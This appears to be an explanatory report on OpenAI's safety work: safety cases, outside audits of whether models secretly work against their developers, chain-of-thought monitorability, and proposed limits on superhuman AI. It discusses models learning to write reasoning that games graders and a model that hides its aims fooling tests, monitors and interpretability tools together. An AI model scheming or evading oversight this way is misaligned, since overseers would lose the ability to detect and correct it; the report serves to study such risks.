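OpenAI concluded in September that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's chain of thought. Later that month it published guidelines for training models more safely, with safety cases as the long-term goal. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can be deadly.

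The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that combine training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring what they do. One recommendation is to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders, since the model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that scores well. The guidelines cover only the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

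In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to complement its own safety cases. Goodfire will examine the inside of models. Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

- Training did not give models an incentive to do this.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
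- Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Seeing no such attempts is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI would have noticed them, and reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to notice. The decline in Astra's monitorability therefore weakens both claims.

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous models and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of those models get past all three, but if the checks all miss the same models, 20% still get through. A model that hides its aims well could fool a test, a monitor and an interpretability tool, so their failures may not be independent.

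Careful use after the tests provides another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and later restored limited access. OpenAI could do this because the failures were recoverable, which a developer can't count on with a much more capable successor.

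OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and evaluates monitorability before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if it went far beyond their understanding.

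To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria centred on how well people can monitor its models. It might therefore have to delay a successor even if the test results were excellent. Altman and Brockman don't specify who would enforce this.
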